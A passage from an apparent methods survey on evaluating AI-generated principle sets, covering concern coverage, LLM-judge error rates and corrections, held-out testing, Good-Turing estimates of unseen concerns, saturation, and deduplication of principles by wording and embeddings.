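Precision can't be calculated from the recall table. The 58 shortlists hold six criteria each, or 348 in total, so at least 130 of the 478 generated criteria have empty columns only because the judge never saw them. Duplicates cause the same problem in a principle set. If a model writes nine principles about accuracy, six of them fill the shortlist for that concern and the other three look unsupported.

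The judge also has to decide different things for coverage and support. A judge assessing coverage should consider whether a chatbot that followed the principle would meet the concern, while a judge assessing support only needs to find something in the source that justifies the principle. For example, the version of P7 that applies only to medical questions would not satisfy people who want the chatbot to admit uncertainty on every subject, so a judge assessing coverage should reject it or call it partial. But this version does reflect something people asked for, so a judge assessing support should not call it unsupported.

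*RubricRAG* (2026) also reports the two failures separately, as the share of reference criteria that the generated rubric misses and the share of generated criteria that match no reference criterion. It calls these unmatched criteria "hallucinations", which is too strong a word if the reference list may be incomplete.

Karkehabadi and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the criteria and to judge the matches, and no person checked its judgements. They acknowledge this and describe all their coverage figures as conditional on the protocol. Only an excerpt of their recall prompt survives, so other researchers cannot repeat the matching exactly.

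### Partial matches and vague principles

Allowing a "partial" verdict gives more detail but makes judges less consistent. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared the verdicts of people and LLM judges who graded research reports against the same criteria. Their agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts and between 0.53 and 0.57 with a middle option, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because three options leave more room for disagreement than two.

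Other studies found the middle of the scale difficult to score. In *AuthTrace* (2026), an LLM and a person scored answers from 0 to 3 and disagreed mainly over whether an answer deserved 1 or 2. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), which checks answers against a list of facts, the LLM chose "partial support" more often than the human assessors did.

An evaluator can record partial matches and report coverage both with them (lenient) and without them (strict). *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) uses a lenient score because a strict one proved too harsh, especially with short lists of facts. Recording partial matches also helps with editing. Karkehabadi and colleagues used a stricter judge on one of their development tasks and attributed 40% of the remaining misses to an omitted name or number, which is easier to fix than a missing idea.

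Vague principles cause the opposite problem. Suppose the set gains a ninth principle, "be helpful and responsible". A lenient judge could match it to all ten concerns, which would raise concern coverage from 50% to 100% without giving the chatbot any guidance on child safety. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) guards against this when judging whether a list of concepts captures what a document is about. Under its judging prompt, only concepts specific to the document earn credit, and a list of five generic ones scores 1 out of 5 even if they broadly fit the subject.

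The vaguer a principle is, the more its matches depend on how the judge interprets it. Clifford and colleagues found that the broad principles Inverse Constitutional AI generates often leave the model applying them to decide which answer is better. When two different models applied the same principle to the same pair of answers and both considered it applicable, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated judgements by one model.

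*C3AI* (2025), a paper on designing constitutions, includes a useful control. The researchers wrote 50 cases, each with one answer that followed a particular principle and one that did not. Llama-3-8B chose the intended answer 90.0% of the time when its prompt contained that principle, and 77.1% of the time when the prompt contained a principle meant for another case. Guessing would have given 50%. The researchers' main explanation for the 77.1% is that many of the principles also applied to cases written for other principles.

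As a similar control for the matching step, the evaluator could add a few decoy concerns that nobody raised, such as "tell users how much energy each answer takes", and check whether any principles match them. A principle that matches several decoys is too vague to count, and a judge that matches decoys to many different principles is too lenient. A vague principle appears in the table as a column full of dots, and the evaluator can report coverage with and without it. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) advises rubric writers to avoid combining a global criterion such as "overall good" with detailed criteria that overlap with it.

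### AutoLibra: matching feedback to ratings

AutoLibra, built by Zhu and colleagues, matches people's comments to the ratings its metrics produce rather than to the metrics' wording. It evaluates agents that browse websites, play text games or hold conversations. Its metrics describe how well an agent performs and are not principles for AI behaviour. The researchers had people check most of the steps.

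In CoGym, where people work alongside an agent, the users themselves gave feedback on 197 runs. For the other datasets, five of the paper's authors read a record of each run and wrote down what the agent had done well or badly, spending less than five minutes per run. They annotated 100 runs each for Sotopia, which simulates social situations, and for WebArena and WebVoyager, which consist of tasks on websites.

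GPT-4o splits each comment into separate points and links each point to the part of the run it refers to. Each point becomes a triple of behaviour, feedback and sign (positive or negative). For example, one CoGym user praised an agent for a consistent holiday plan but complained that it had frozen towards the end. The positive triple links the praise to the agent's work on a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the negative triple records that the agent froze.

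Another model, o3-mini, groups similar triples into metrics, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour. A metric can cover both praise and complaints. For instance, the complaint about freezing belongs with another user's praise for an agent that wrote and ran a script quickly, because both are about responsiveness.

The same model then rates every run on every metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. GPT-4o looks for a positive rating to match each positive point about the run, and a negative rating to match each negative point. Coverage is the share of points that have a match:

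$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{points matched to a rating with the same sign}}{\text{all points in the feedback}}$$

A search over different numbers of metrics found a best coverage of 60% on Sotopia and 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager. Coverage was less than 5% lower on held-out feedback. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour from the metrics reduced coverage by up to 30%, with the largest drop on CoGym. Constitutions often consist of one-line principles without examples, so adding examples might make the principles easier to match and apply.

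A coverage score can be low either because no metric addresses the point a person raised, or because the judge gave the wrong rating on a metric that does. For example, if a user complains that a recipe contains no quinoa, but the judge gives the agent +1 for meeting the requirements of the task, the complaint counts as uncovered even though a metric exists for it. The first problem requires a new metric, and the second requires a clearer definition or a better judge. To tell which problem occurred, someone has to read the unmatched points and check whether an existing metric should have matched them.

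For each dataset, including the puzzle game Baba-Is-AI, human experts checked 40 randomly chosen instances of every step except the grouping into metrics, which would have taken too long to check. The table shows the percentage they marked as fully correct.

| Step | CoGym | Sotopia | WebArena | WebVoyager | Baba-Is-AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting feedback and linking it to the run | 95 | 95 | 98 | 93 | 93 | 95 |
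| Rating the run on the metrics | 90 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| Matching feedback to ratings | 98 | 90 | 85 | 83 | 95 | 90 |

Sotopia had the lowest coverage of the four datasets with published curves, and also the least accurate ratings. Zhu and colleagues think the variety of its tasks explains the low coverage, but wrong ratings may account for some of it. On WebVoyager, every sampled rating was correct, but about one matching decision in six was wrong. The published check doesn't separate false matches from missed ones, so the 88% coverage could be too high or too low. The samples are also small, so the margin of error is 4 percentage points for the averages and about 12 points for the WebVoyager matching figure.

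AutoLibra's metrics had high coverage but still missed a known type of failure. Earlier researchers had attributed 25% of the failures on WebVoyager to difficulties with visual information, and none of the metrics matched that category. The annotators had read the runs as text, without screenshots, so their comments were unlikely to mention such difficulties.

### How well LLM judges recognise the same requirement

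An LLM judge can accept too many matches or too few. Its sensitivity is the share of true matches it accepts, and its specificity is the share of non-matches it rejects.

*SECA* (2025), a study of rewordings that lead chatbots into false answers, used a lenient LLM judge to decide whether each reworded question still meant the same as the original. The judge accepted every rewording that the human annotators accepted (100% sensitivity), but one annotator agreed with only 77% of its acceptances and the other with 68%. Combined with the published accuracy, these figures imply a specificity of about 75% and 68%, respectively.

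The judge in *Beyond Case Law* (2026) was too strict. It compared answers to legal questions with official answers and marked 62.1% correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity was 97%. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific. The direction of the error probably depends on the task and the prompt, so evaluators cannot assume these rates apply to other tasks or prompts.

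Some results are more encouraging. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the models that rated answer accuracy most like humans reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.82, compared with a human average of 0.80. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people reviewed 1,072 pairs of reworded questions that an automatic check had accepted as equivalent, and agreed with 97% to 98% of the decisions. The reviewers saw only accepted pairs, so the study doesn't measure how often the check rejected equivalent pairs.

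Agreement is lower when the judge has to grade similarity of meaning. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts and an LLM scored lists of five answers for how consistent the answers were in meaning. The LLM gave the experts' agreed score 66% of the time and came within one point of it 91% of the time.

*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies a task closer to matching principles to concerns. People and five language models rated how well the names, descriptions and quotations of themes from an employee survey fitted together. The models gave the same rating as the people 76% to 79% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.44. Two of the models agreed with each other 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that their ratings are right. These models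 are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Overall agreement is also misleading when one verdict is rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compares model and human checks of BLiMP, a grammar test made of sentence pairs. A panel of three models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of the pairs but found only 11% of the faulty ones. A panel of five people agreed with it on 93.4% but found 44% of the faulty ones. Matches between principles and concerns are also rare. In the worked example, only 7 of the 80 cells contain a dot, so a judge that rejected every match would be right 91% of the time but report zero coverage.

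Using the same model to write principles and match them to concerns adds another risk, because models often overrate their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program could verify. On coding problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, although it made few errors overall. On an instruction-following test, most models showed some bias, but it was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias without removing it.

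Judges can also favour answers from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also tend to favour their own families. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of the three judges slightly favoured their own family, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, but the third had a 2.8-point preference against its own.

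These family studies measure how highly a judge rates an answer, not whether it more readily matches its own family's principles to concerns. The themes in Bedemariam and colleagues' study came from a Claude model, and the two Claude judges agreed with people slightly more than the other three models did.

In matching, a shared misreading may be a bigger problem than favouritism. If a model treats respect as part of friendliness when it splits the comments, it may do the same when it judges the matches, and the gap in coverage of respect would go undetected. A judge from another model family is more likely to expose the gap, though it may also conflate the two.

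### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the evaluator can estimate what coverage would have been without its errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $\theta$ be the true coverage, $p$ the coverage according to the judge, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge's figure includes the covered concerns it recognises and the uncovered ones it wrongly accepts:

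$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected coverage:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If observed coverage is 80%, sensitivity 90% and specificity 95%, the result is

$$\theta=\frac{0.80-0.05}{0.85}\approx 88\%$$

This judge misses more matches than it falsely reports, so true coverage is higher than observed coverage. If a more lenient judge with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity produced the same observed coverage of 80%, true coverage would be 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%.

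The judge's sensitivity and specificity must be measured on whole concerns, because the judge has several chances to find a match for each one. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5% of non-matching pairs and considers six principles per concern. If its errors are independent, it will find at least one false match for $1-0.95^6$, or about 26%, of the uncovered concerns. Its specificity for concerns is then 74% rather than 95%. With sensitivity still at 90%, the corrected coverage is 84% instead of 88%.

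To estimate the rates, people read the whole principle set and decide whether it covers each concern in a sample. Suppose they find that it covers 60 concerns and omits 40, and that the judge was right about 54 of the 60 (90%) and 38 of the 40 (95%), which are the rates in the example. If the observed coverage of 80% comes from another 100 concerns, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 76% to 100%.

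More checks would narrow the interval. At high coverage, most of them should go to covered concerns, because errors in the sensitivity estimate affect the result much more than errors in the specificity estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten covered and ten uncovered concerns to work out the best division. If the full list has only a hundred or so concerns, it is simpler for people to check them all. The correction is more useful for lists of thousands of concerns, or for comparing many principle sets.

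A mistake about one frequent concern can change mention-weighted coverage substantially. If the judge missed both matches for accuracy in the worked example, weighted coverage would fall from 83% to 53%. People can prevent the largest errors by checking the matches for the most frequent concerns themselves.

The correction treats people's judgements as the truth, even though people also disagree about what a principle covers. It requires a judge that is better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. The sample that people judge must be representative of both the covered and the uncovered concerns, and the judge must use the same prompt and shortlisting procedure throughout. The judge's error rates must depend only on whether a concern is covered, not on which model wrote the principles.

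*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it evaluates. When Mistral Large judged two models' answers to biology questions, its sensitivity and specificity added up to 109% for one model, barely above the 100% expected by chance, and 138% for the other. In one of the paper's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

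The same mistake is possible with principle sets. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on a set from another model family, but 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity on a set from its own family. If both sets have an observed coverage of 80%, applying the first pair of rates to both gives a corrected coverage of 88% for each, when the true figures are 88% and 77%. A fair comparison requires people to check a separate sample of the judge's decisions for each set.

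## Testing the set on source items held back from its generation

A coverage figure can be too high even after the evaluator has corrected every judging error. In the worked example, the language model wrote its eight principles from the same comments the evaluator then used to score them. The company presumably also wants to know whether the principles cover the concerns of customers who haven't written in yet. To estimate this, the evaluator holds back some source items, generates the principles from the rest, and measures coverage on the held-out items.

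### Why the generating items give too high a figure

A model that proposes a principle after reading a comment will usually propose one that matches that comment. For example, if a customer complains that the chatbot got the date of a local festival wrong, the model might write "check the dates of local events". This principle matches the comment it was generated from, but it will match few comments from new customers, whose one-off complaints will be about other things.

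Tuning inflates the coverage score further. Developers try several prompts, numbers of groups and thresholds, and keep the version with the best score, but part of its lead is luck with these comments. Zhu and colleagues, whose AutoLibra method produces metrics for AI agents rather than principles, generated 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics. They kept the sets whose coverage was within one percentage point of the best, chose the least redundant of these, and repeated the search around that size until the scores settled. The set with the best of 20 scores will tend to score lower on new feedback.

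The list of concerns can also hide gaps. If the evaluator compiles it only from the comments used to generate the principles, it will leave out any concern that only other people raise.

### How to split the source

The evaluator should split the source by person, or by document if the source consists of documents. Someone who asks for respect in one answer is likely to ask for it in the next. If one answer helps generate the set and the other tests it, the test mostly measures whether the set covers people it has already drawn on. For the same reason, copies of a campaign letter should all go on one side of the split, even if different people sent them.

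In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) used 668 interviews from one organisation, which they cut into 13,166 passages. Eight language models drew up lists of categories from 15 interviews on each of six themes, then applied them to all 668 interviews. The error margins treated every passage as independent, but passages from one interview resemble each other, so the researchers concluded that the margins were not good enough for significance tests.

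Their design came close to a held-out test, since 578 of the 668 interviews were not used to create the categories. But they calculated coverage on all the interviews together, so we can't tell whether it was lower on the unseen ones. Depending on the model, between 61% and 75% of passages received at least one category, and some of the rest may have been irrelevant.

The held-out comments must be set aside before any clustering or tuning, because comments included in the clustering influence which candidate principles survive. Prompt writers should not read the held-out comments. If they change a prompt after a disappointing held-out score and test again, they have tuned on those comments, and a fair test then requires a third, unused portion.

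The list of concerns should come from both portions. The same coders should work through both, preferably without knowing which is which, and the same judge should do the matching, because a change of judge alone can shift the result. When Tamme and colleagues had eight models apply one shared list of categories, the models' agreement with each other was about 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, while each model's agreement with itself over repeated runs was between 0.78 and 0.91.

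Holding comments back may cause the model to miss a rare concern. After the test, the company can generate a final set from all the comments. The held-out figure then describes the procedure, and may slightly understate the final set's coverage because that set draws on more comments. If there are few comments, the evaluator can instead divide the people who wrote them into five groups and generate five sets, leaving out a different group each time. Each comment is then used for testing once, but the average describes those five sets and not the final one.

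### The worked example, split in half

Suppose the company had split its customers into two groups with 50 mentions each, and the model had produced the same eight principles from one group's comments.

| Concern | Generating half | Held-out half | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15 | 15 | yes |
| Politeness | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Brevity | 8 | 7 | yes |
| Privacy | 6 | 4 | yes |
| Admitting uncertainty | 4 | 4 | yes |
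| Refusing dangerous help | 3 | 3 | no |
| Fairness | 2 | 2 | no |
| No manipulation | 1 | 2 | no |
| Disclosing that it is an AI | 1 | 1 | no |
| Child safety | 0 | 2 | no |

Mention-weighted coverage is 43 out of 50, or 86%, on the generating half, and 40 out of 50, or 80%, on the held-out half. The drop is in the expected direction, but 50 mentions are too few to establish it. The margin of error of the held-out figure, at 95% confidence, is

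$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{50}}\approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, so coverage among all customers could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. The company would need about 170 held-out mentions to reduce the margin to the six points of the observed drop, and more to be confident that the drop is real.

This formula treats the 50 mentions as independent. If they came from 20 people, the true margin would probably be wider. To estimate that margin, the evaluator can draw 20 people at random from the held-out group, allowing repeats, and recalculate coverage from all their mentions. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results gives a range that accounts for possible similarity between mentions from the same person.

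The individual misses are more informative than the six-point gap. Eight of the ten uncovered mentions are about dangerous help, fairness, manipulation and disclosure. The generating half contained all four concerns, so either the model didn't write principles for them or the pipeline removed those principles later. The other two mentions are about child safety, which nobody in the generating half raised. Better prompts would not have helped there, but more comments might have. An evaluator who drew up the list from the generating half alone would have left out those two mentions and reported 40 out of 48, or 83%.

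When Zhu and colleagues tested AutoLibra on a random 20% of the agents' runs that they had held out, they found that coverage was less than 5% lower on the held-out feedback. They had expected some drop, because each metric includes examples of good and bad behaviour taken from the generating runs. The result is encouraging, but the test was small. Each dataset had 100 runs, so 20 were held out, and each comment contained one or two points on average, which makes 20 to 40 points in all. At 88% coverage and 30 points, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true drop could easily have been larger.

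Zhu and colleagues also split by run rather than by person. For most datasets, the same five researchers wrote all the feedback. The held-out test therefore shows that the metrics carry over to new runs described by the same people, but other users might care about different things.

### Estimating how much the source has missed

Child safety turned up in the held-out half because two people happened to raise it. Other concerns may be missing from both halves. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives a formula that can estimate how often such concerns would come up. Good credits the formula to Alan Turing, and it is now called the Good-Turing estimate. In a random sample of animals, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the number of species seen exactly once, $n_1$, divided by the number of animals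 in the sample, $N$.

For concerns, $n_1$ is the number of concerns mentioned once and $N$ is the total number of mentions. Two concerns in the generating half, manipulation and disclosure, are mentioned once each, so the estimate is 2 out of 50, or 4%.

The reasoning is easy to follow if one removes each mention in turn and checks whether its concern would then be missing from the sample. It would be missing for exactly those mentions that are the only ones of their kind, which is 2 of the 50. The formal argument is almost as short. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a mention is about concern $i$. The next mention is about a new concern if it concerns $i$ and none of the previous $N$ did:

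$$P(\text{new})=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

In a sample of $N+1$ mentions, the expected number of concerns that occur exactly once is

$$E_{N+1}(n_1)=(N+1)\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

Dividing the second expression by $N+1$ gives the first. Replacing the expected number with the observed one, and $N+1$ with $N$, gives $n_1/N$.

Without a held-out test, the evaluator can still lower the coverage figure to account for concerns missing from the source. If 4% of future mentions are about such concerns, and the other concerns keep their relative shares, coverage on new comments would be about 0.96 × 86%, or 83%. This rough adjustment doesn't correct for principles that fit individual comments too closely.

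In the example, 2 of the 50 held-out mentions are about a new concern, which matches the predicted 4%. With such small numbers, the agreement is luck. The held-out half contains only one concern with a single mention, so an estimate based on that half would have been 2%. Over all 100 mentions, every concern occurs at least twice, so the estimate is zero, but 100 mentions are too few to conclude that customers have no other concerns. Good says that the method works better the larger $n_1$ is.

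The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the concerns. Splitting "accuracy" into a dozen specific complaints raises the estimate because it creates more concerns with a single mention, and merging rare concerns lowers it. If the analyst fails to merge two wordings of the same concern, they look like two rare concerns. Repetition by one person lowers the estimate. If the only customer worried about manipulation mentions it three times, the concern no longer counts as rare, so it is better to count how many people raised each concern than how many times it was mentioned.

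An unseen share of 4% could be one concern or forty very rare ones. Efron and Thisted (1976) studied a similar problem with Shakespeare's vocabulary. His works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They calculated that he knew at least about 35,000 more, but noted that no upper bound is possible. Likewise, no calculation can prove that a list of concerns is complete.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies a smoothed version of the estimate to language models, to estimate how much knowledge, such as theorems, a model has but has not yet produced. A developer could use the same technique to judge whether more prompting would produce new candidate principles. The result would describe what the model can still propose, which may have little to do with what the public still wants to say. Nobody seems to have tested either use on principles for AI behaviour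 yet.

Every version of the Good-Turing estimate assumes that new comments come from the same kinds of people answering the same questions. It would not have shown that the HelpSteer2 annotators rarely had the opportunity to complain about safety.

### Saturation

Qualitative researchers decide less formally when they have enough interviews. They read the interviews one by one, label what people say with codes, and speak of saturation when further interviews produce no new codes. *Reflections on Inductive Thematic Saturation as a potential metric* (De Paoli and Mathis, 2024) cites a review that put saturation at 12 to 13 interviews on average.

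De Paoli and Mathis propose a way to measure saturation when a language model does the coding. The model (GPT-3.5 in their case) codes one interview at a time and checks each new code against those it already has. The researchers then compare how fast the unique and total code counts grow. If nearly every code is new, the two counts grow at about the same rate, and at saturation the unique count stops growing. An evaluator could plot both counts for concerns.

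The curves depend as much on the prompt as on the interviews. De Paoli and Mathis prompted the model for the 15 most relevant themes from every interview, whether it contained five or thirty. A fixed number can make the model invent distinctions in a thin interview and drop rare concerns from a rich one. The model is also used to identify duplicate codes, so one that merges codes too readily will reach saturation early.

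*Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (Parkington, Teferra and colleagues, 2025) shows that early saturation can be misleading. The study compared a human analyst with two versions of GPT-4o on 99 interviews with healthcare workers who had taken part in a virtual-reality simulation. One version of the model found no new codes after 10 to 15 interviews, and the other found none after 15 to 20. The analyst needed between 90 and 99. The analyst reached saturation on common topics within 20 to 30 interviews, but kept finding new codes until the end in scattered remarks, such as those about the realism of the simulation.

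The analyst finished with 65 detailed codes and the model with 22. Both versions' results lacked three of the nine themes that the human researchers identified. The model stopped finding new material while the interviews still contained some, because its categories had become so broad that whatever came next fit into them. This was one model from 2024, and newer ones may miss less, but an evaluator who relies on a model's saturation curve should have a person code some of the later items from scratch.

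Saturation on one topic is also weak evidence of saturation on another. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, the 20th to 26th participants added no new codes on one research question, but new points kept emerging on two others until the 24th and 26th participants. In a principle set, common concerns such as accuracy will probably reach saturation long before child safety or manipulation, so a single curve for the whole list can level off while rare, serious concerns are still appearing.

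### Predicting held-out preferences

If the source consists of choices between two answers, another held-out test is whether the principles predict choices that the model hasn't seen. Clifford and colleagues ran this test on three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) with six language models, for a total of 18 configurations. They used 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs from AlpacaEval, and 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs from each of the other two.

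Clifford and colleagues propose principles and apply them to each pair much as Inverse Constitutional AI does, but they treat the last step, making a single prediction from the 30 selected principles, as a separate task. A fixed rule, such as a majority vote, can combine the principles' separate verdicts, or an LLM judge can read the whole list and decide directly.

In the results for AlpacaEval and the model DeepSeek v3.1 Chat, the selected principles overfit the training pairs badly. Their median accuracy on those pairs was 100%, but their median applicability rate was 0.4%, or about two pairs out of 520. A principle with no predictive value has a one-in-four chance of being right about both of two pairs, so many principles in a large candidate pool will look perfect by chance. On the held-out pairs, median accuracy fell to 59.7% and the median applicability rate fell to zero, so at least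 half of the principles applied to none of those pairs.

The LLM judge's accuracy with the same list hardly changed, at 67.3% on the training pairs and 68.0% on the held-out ones, while that of a majority vote fell from 70.0% to 61.7%. This is probably because the judge had to choose one of the answers even when no principle applied, and fell back on its own idea of a good answer. Even without a list, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of Findeis and colleagues' reversed AlpacaEval labels, and therefore with about 73% of the original ones. The models and pairs differ, but a score of 68% with a list does not prove that the accuracy came from the list.

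Clifford and colleagues tried to improve the principles with a method called ICAI+. It tests each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs and discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong. A model rewrites principles that are only moderately accurate, using cases where they succeeded and cases where they failed. The original method produced rules such as "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags," while ICAI+ produced broader rules with exceptions, such as favouring concrete details unless the prompt asks for brevity.

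Averaged over the 18 configurations, the new principles had an applicability rate of about 51% on the training pairs, compared with 14% for the original method. But the LLM judge's accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 64.5% to 65.5%, with a margin of error of about two points on each figure. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions for each way of combining the verdicts.

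| Method of combining | Original, training | Original, held-out | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reads the whole list | 66.4 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 69.5 | 60.7 | 70.2 | 64.6 |
| Most accurate applicable principle decides | 65.2 | 60.1 | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Many decision trees combined (LightGBM) | 68.8 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 64.6 |
| Single decision tree | 63.2 | 58.0 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

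Under the original method, the majority vote's accuracy fell almost nine points from training to testing. Clifford and colleagues had selected the 30 principles to maximise its accuracy on the training pairs, so the training figure reflects that tuning. ICAI+ reduced the drop to under six points and almost closed the gap between the majority vote and the LLM judge. The single decision tree did worst, partly because trees are an inefficient way to count votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree would need at least 16,384 end points to reproduce a majority vote of 29 principles exactly.

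Two methods can have similar accuracy but make different predictions. With the original principles, the LLM judge and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4% of the held-out pairs. ICAI+ raised this to 78.4%, but more than a fifth of the predictions still depended on how the principles were combined, which the list does not specify.

ICAI+ did little to reduce the disagreement between models over single principles. With the original principles, two different models agreed 83% of the time on whether a principle applied, while repeated runs of one model agreed 87% of the time. With ICAI+, two different models agreed 81% of the time. They agreed on which answer was better 72% of the time with the original principles and 73% with ICAI+. Some of the disagreement comes from one weak model, GPT-5.4-nano. Without it, the 72% would be 75%, which is still below the figure for repeated runs of one model.

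Held-out accuracy depends on the list, the judge and the rule for combining verdicts, so anyone who publishes a figure should name all three. It also helps to publish the accuracy of the same judge without a list, and of a majority vote, which has no built-in preferences.

### Why accurate predictions do not show coverage

Findeis and colleagues point out that quite different lists can fit the same preferences, and such lists can also predict held-out choices about equally well. Clifford and colleagues print the start of two lists generated from PRISM, one by DeepSeek, which predicted 65.7% of the held-out choices, and one by GPT-4o-mini, which predicted 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles favour answers that show understanding of the user's concern, consider relationships or stay in character. GPT-4o-mini's favour answers that invite further discussion, give cleaning steps or include "practical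 cashflow management advice". The researchers picked this pair because the scores were close, which means it shows that such cases exist but not that they are common.

Neither excerpt would do well on coverage. The first ten principles of each list include nothing on factual accuracy, safety, fairness or privacy, though PRISM participants often mentioned factuality and fairness in their own statements. The other 20 principles in each list may fill some of these gaps, but the accuracy figures don't show whether they do.

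Rare concerns have too little effect on accuracy for the test to detect them. Suppose that the privacy principle, P6, applies to 4 of every 100 test pairs and predicts all of them correctly. Without P6, the judge would have to guess and would get about half of them right, so accuracy would fall by about two percentage points. With 400 test pairs and an accuracy of around 65%, the margin of error is nearly five points, so the loss would be too small to detect, even though removing P6 lowers both coverage figures by ten points.

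Conversely, a principle against manipulation may express something many people want and still predict nothing, because neither answer in an ordinary pair is manipulative. Selecting principles by held-out accuracy would remove it without lowering that accuracy.

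## Finding duplicates and paraphrases by their wording

A set can do well on held-out items and still repeat itself, because coverage counts a concern once no matter how many principles match it. To calculate the redundancy rate, someone has to decide which principles have the same meaning. Suppose the duplicates in the worked example read as follows:

- P1: "Give correct information."
- P2: "Do not state anything false."
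- P4: "Keep answers short."
- P5: "Leave out unnecessary detail."

A person reading all eight principles would see that two ideas occur twice, which gives the redundancy rate of 25%. With hundreds of candidates, developers leave this work to software. The methods range from comparing characters to having a language model compare meanings. Most of the evidence on them comes from work on criteria for grading answers and metrics for AI agents, so it applies to constitutions only by analogy.

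### Exact matches

The simplest program deletes any principle whose text matches an earlier one, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It takes almost no compute and never merges two differently worded rules. But it finds none of the duplicates in the example, so the measured redundancy rate would be zero.

Exact matching finds far more duplicates when the principles are short labels. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn people's written comments on chatbot answers into labels such as "clarity", each with a yes or a no. This produced about 33,000 labels, of which 1,414 were unique. They do not explain how they counted unique labels, but they probably counted distinct wordings, since their examples include both "clarity" and "clarity of guidance". If so, exact matching would shorten the list by 96%.

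The number of distinct meanings is probably lower still, because Wang and colleagues note that different people write "correctness", "accuracy" and "accuracy of information" for much the same thing. The 96% is not comparable to the redundancy rate of a principle set, because each label describes a particular answer. "Clarity" recurs because people commented on the clarity of many answers.

### Embeddings with a threshold

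A program can find paraphrases by comparing embeddings and treating two principles as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues used this technique to check whether annotators agreed. They kept a label only if every other annotator of the same answer had given a label with a similarity above 0.8. After spot checks at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, they chose 0.8 because it matched synonyms without requiring the same words. The filter reduced 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 33,000 if matching labels from three annotators count as one.

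Wang and colleagues knew that the filter would discard many correct labels, and accepted this because they had plenty. The tradeoff is different when removing duplicates. If the threshold is too high, paraphrases stay in the set, and if it is too low, the program merges different rules and loses one of them. A threshold that works for one-word labels may also be wrong for full sentences or for another embedding model.

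A more serious weakness is that embeddings reflect the subject of a rule as well as what it requires. "Keep answers short" and "Give long answers" have the same subject, so their embeddings may be closer together than those of "Keep answers short" and "Leave out unnecessary detail". Merging the opposites would hide a disagreement among the people who wrote the comments. Looking for the word "not" doesn't solve the problem, because P1 and P2 mean the same thing although only P2 contains the word.

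Embedding models differ in how often they place opposite principles close together, so evaluators should test the one they use. They can write a paraphrase and an opposite for each of 20 principles and count how often the opposite is closer to the original than the paraphrase is. If this happens more than once or twice, they should use the similarity score only to select pairs for a person or an LLM judge to read.

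### K-means

Inverse Constitutional AI sorts its candidate principles with k-means, which needs the number of groups, *k*, in advance. K-means looks for groups that minimise the total squared distance between the principles and the centres of their groups:

$$\min_{C_1,\dots,C_k}\ \sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_j$ is a group, $x$ is the embedding of a principle in it, and $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group.

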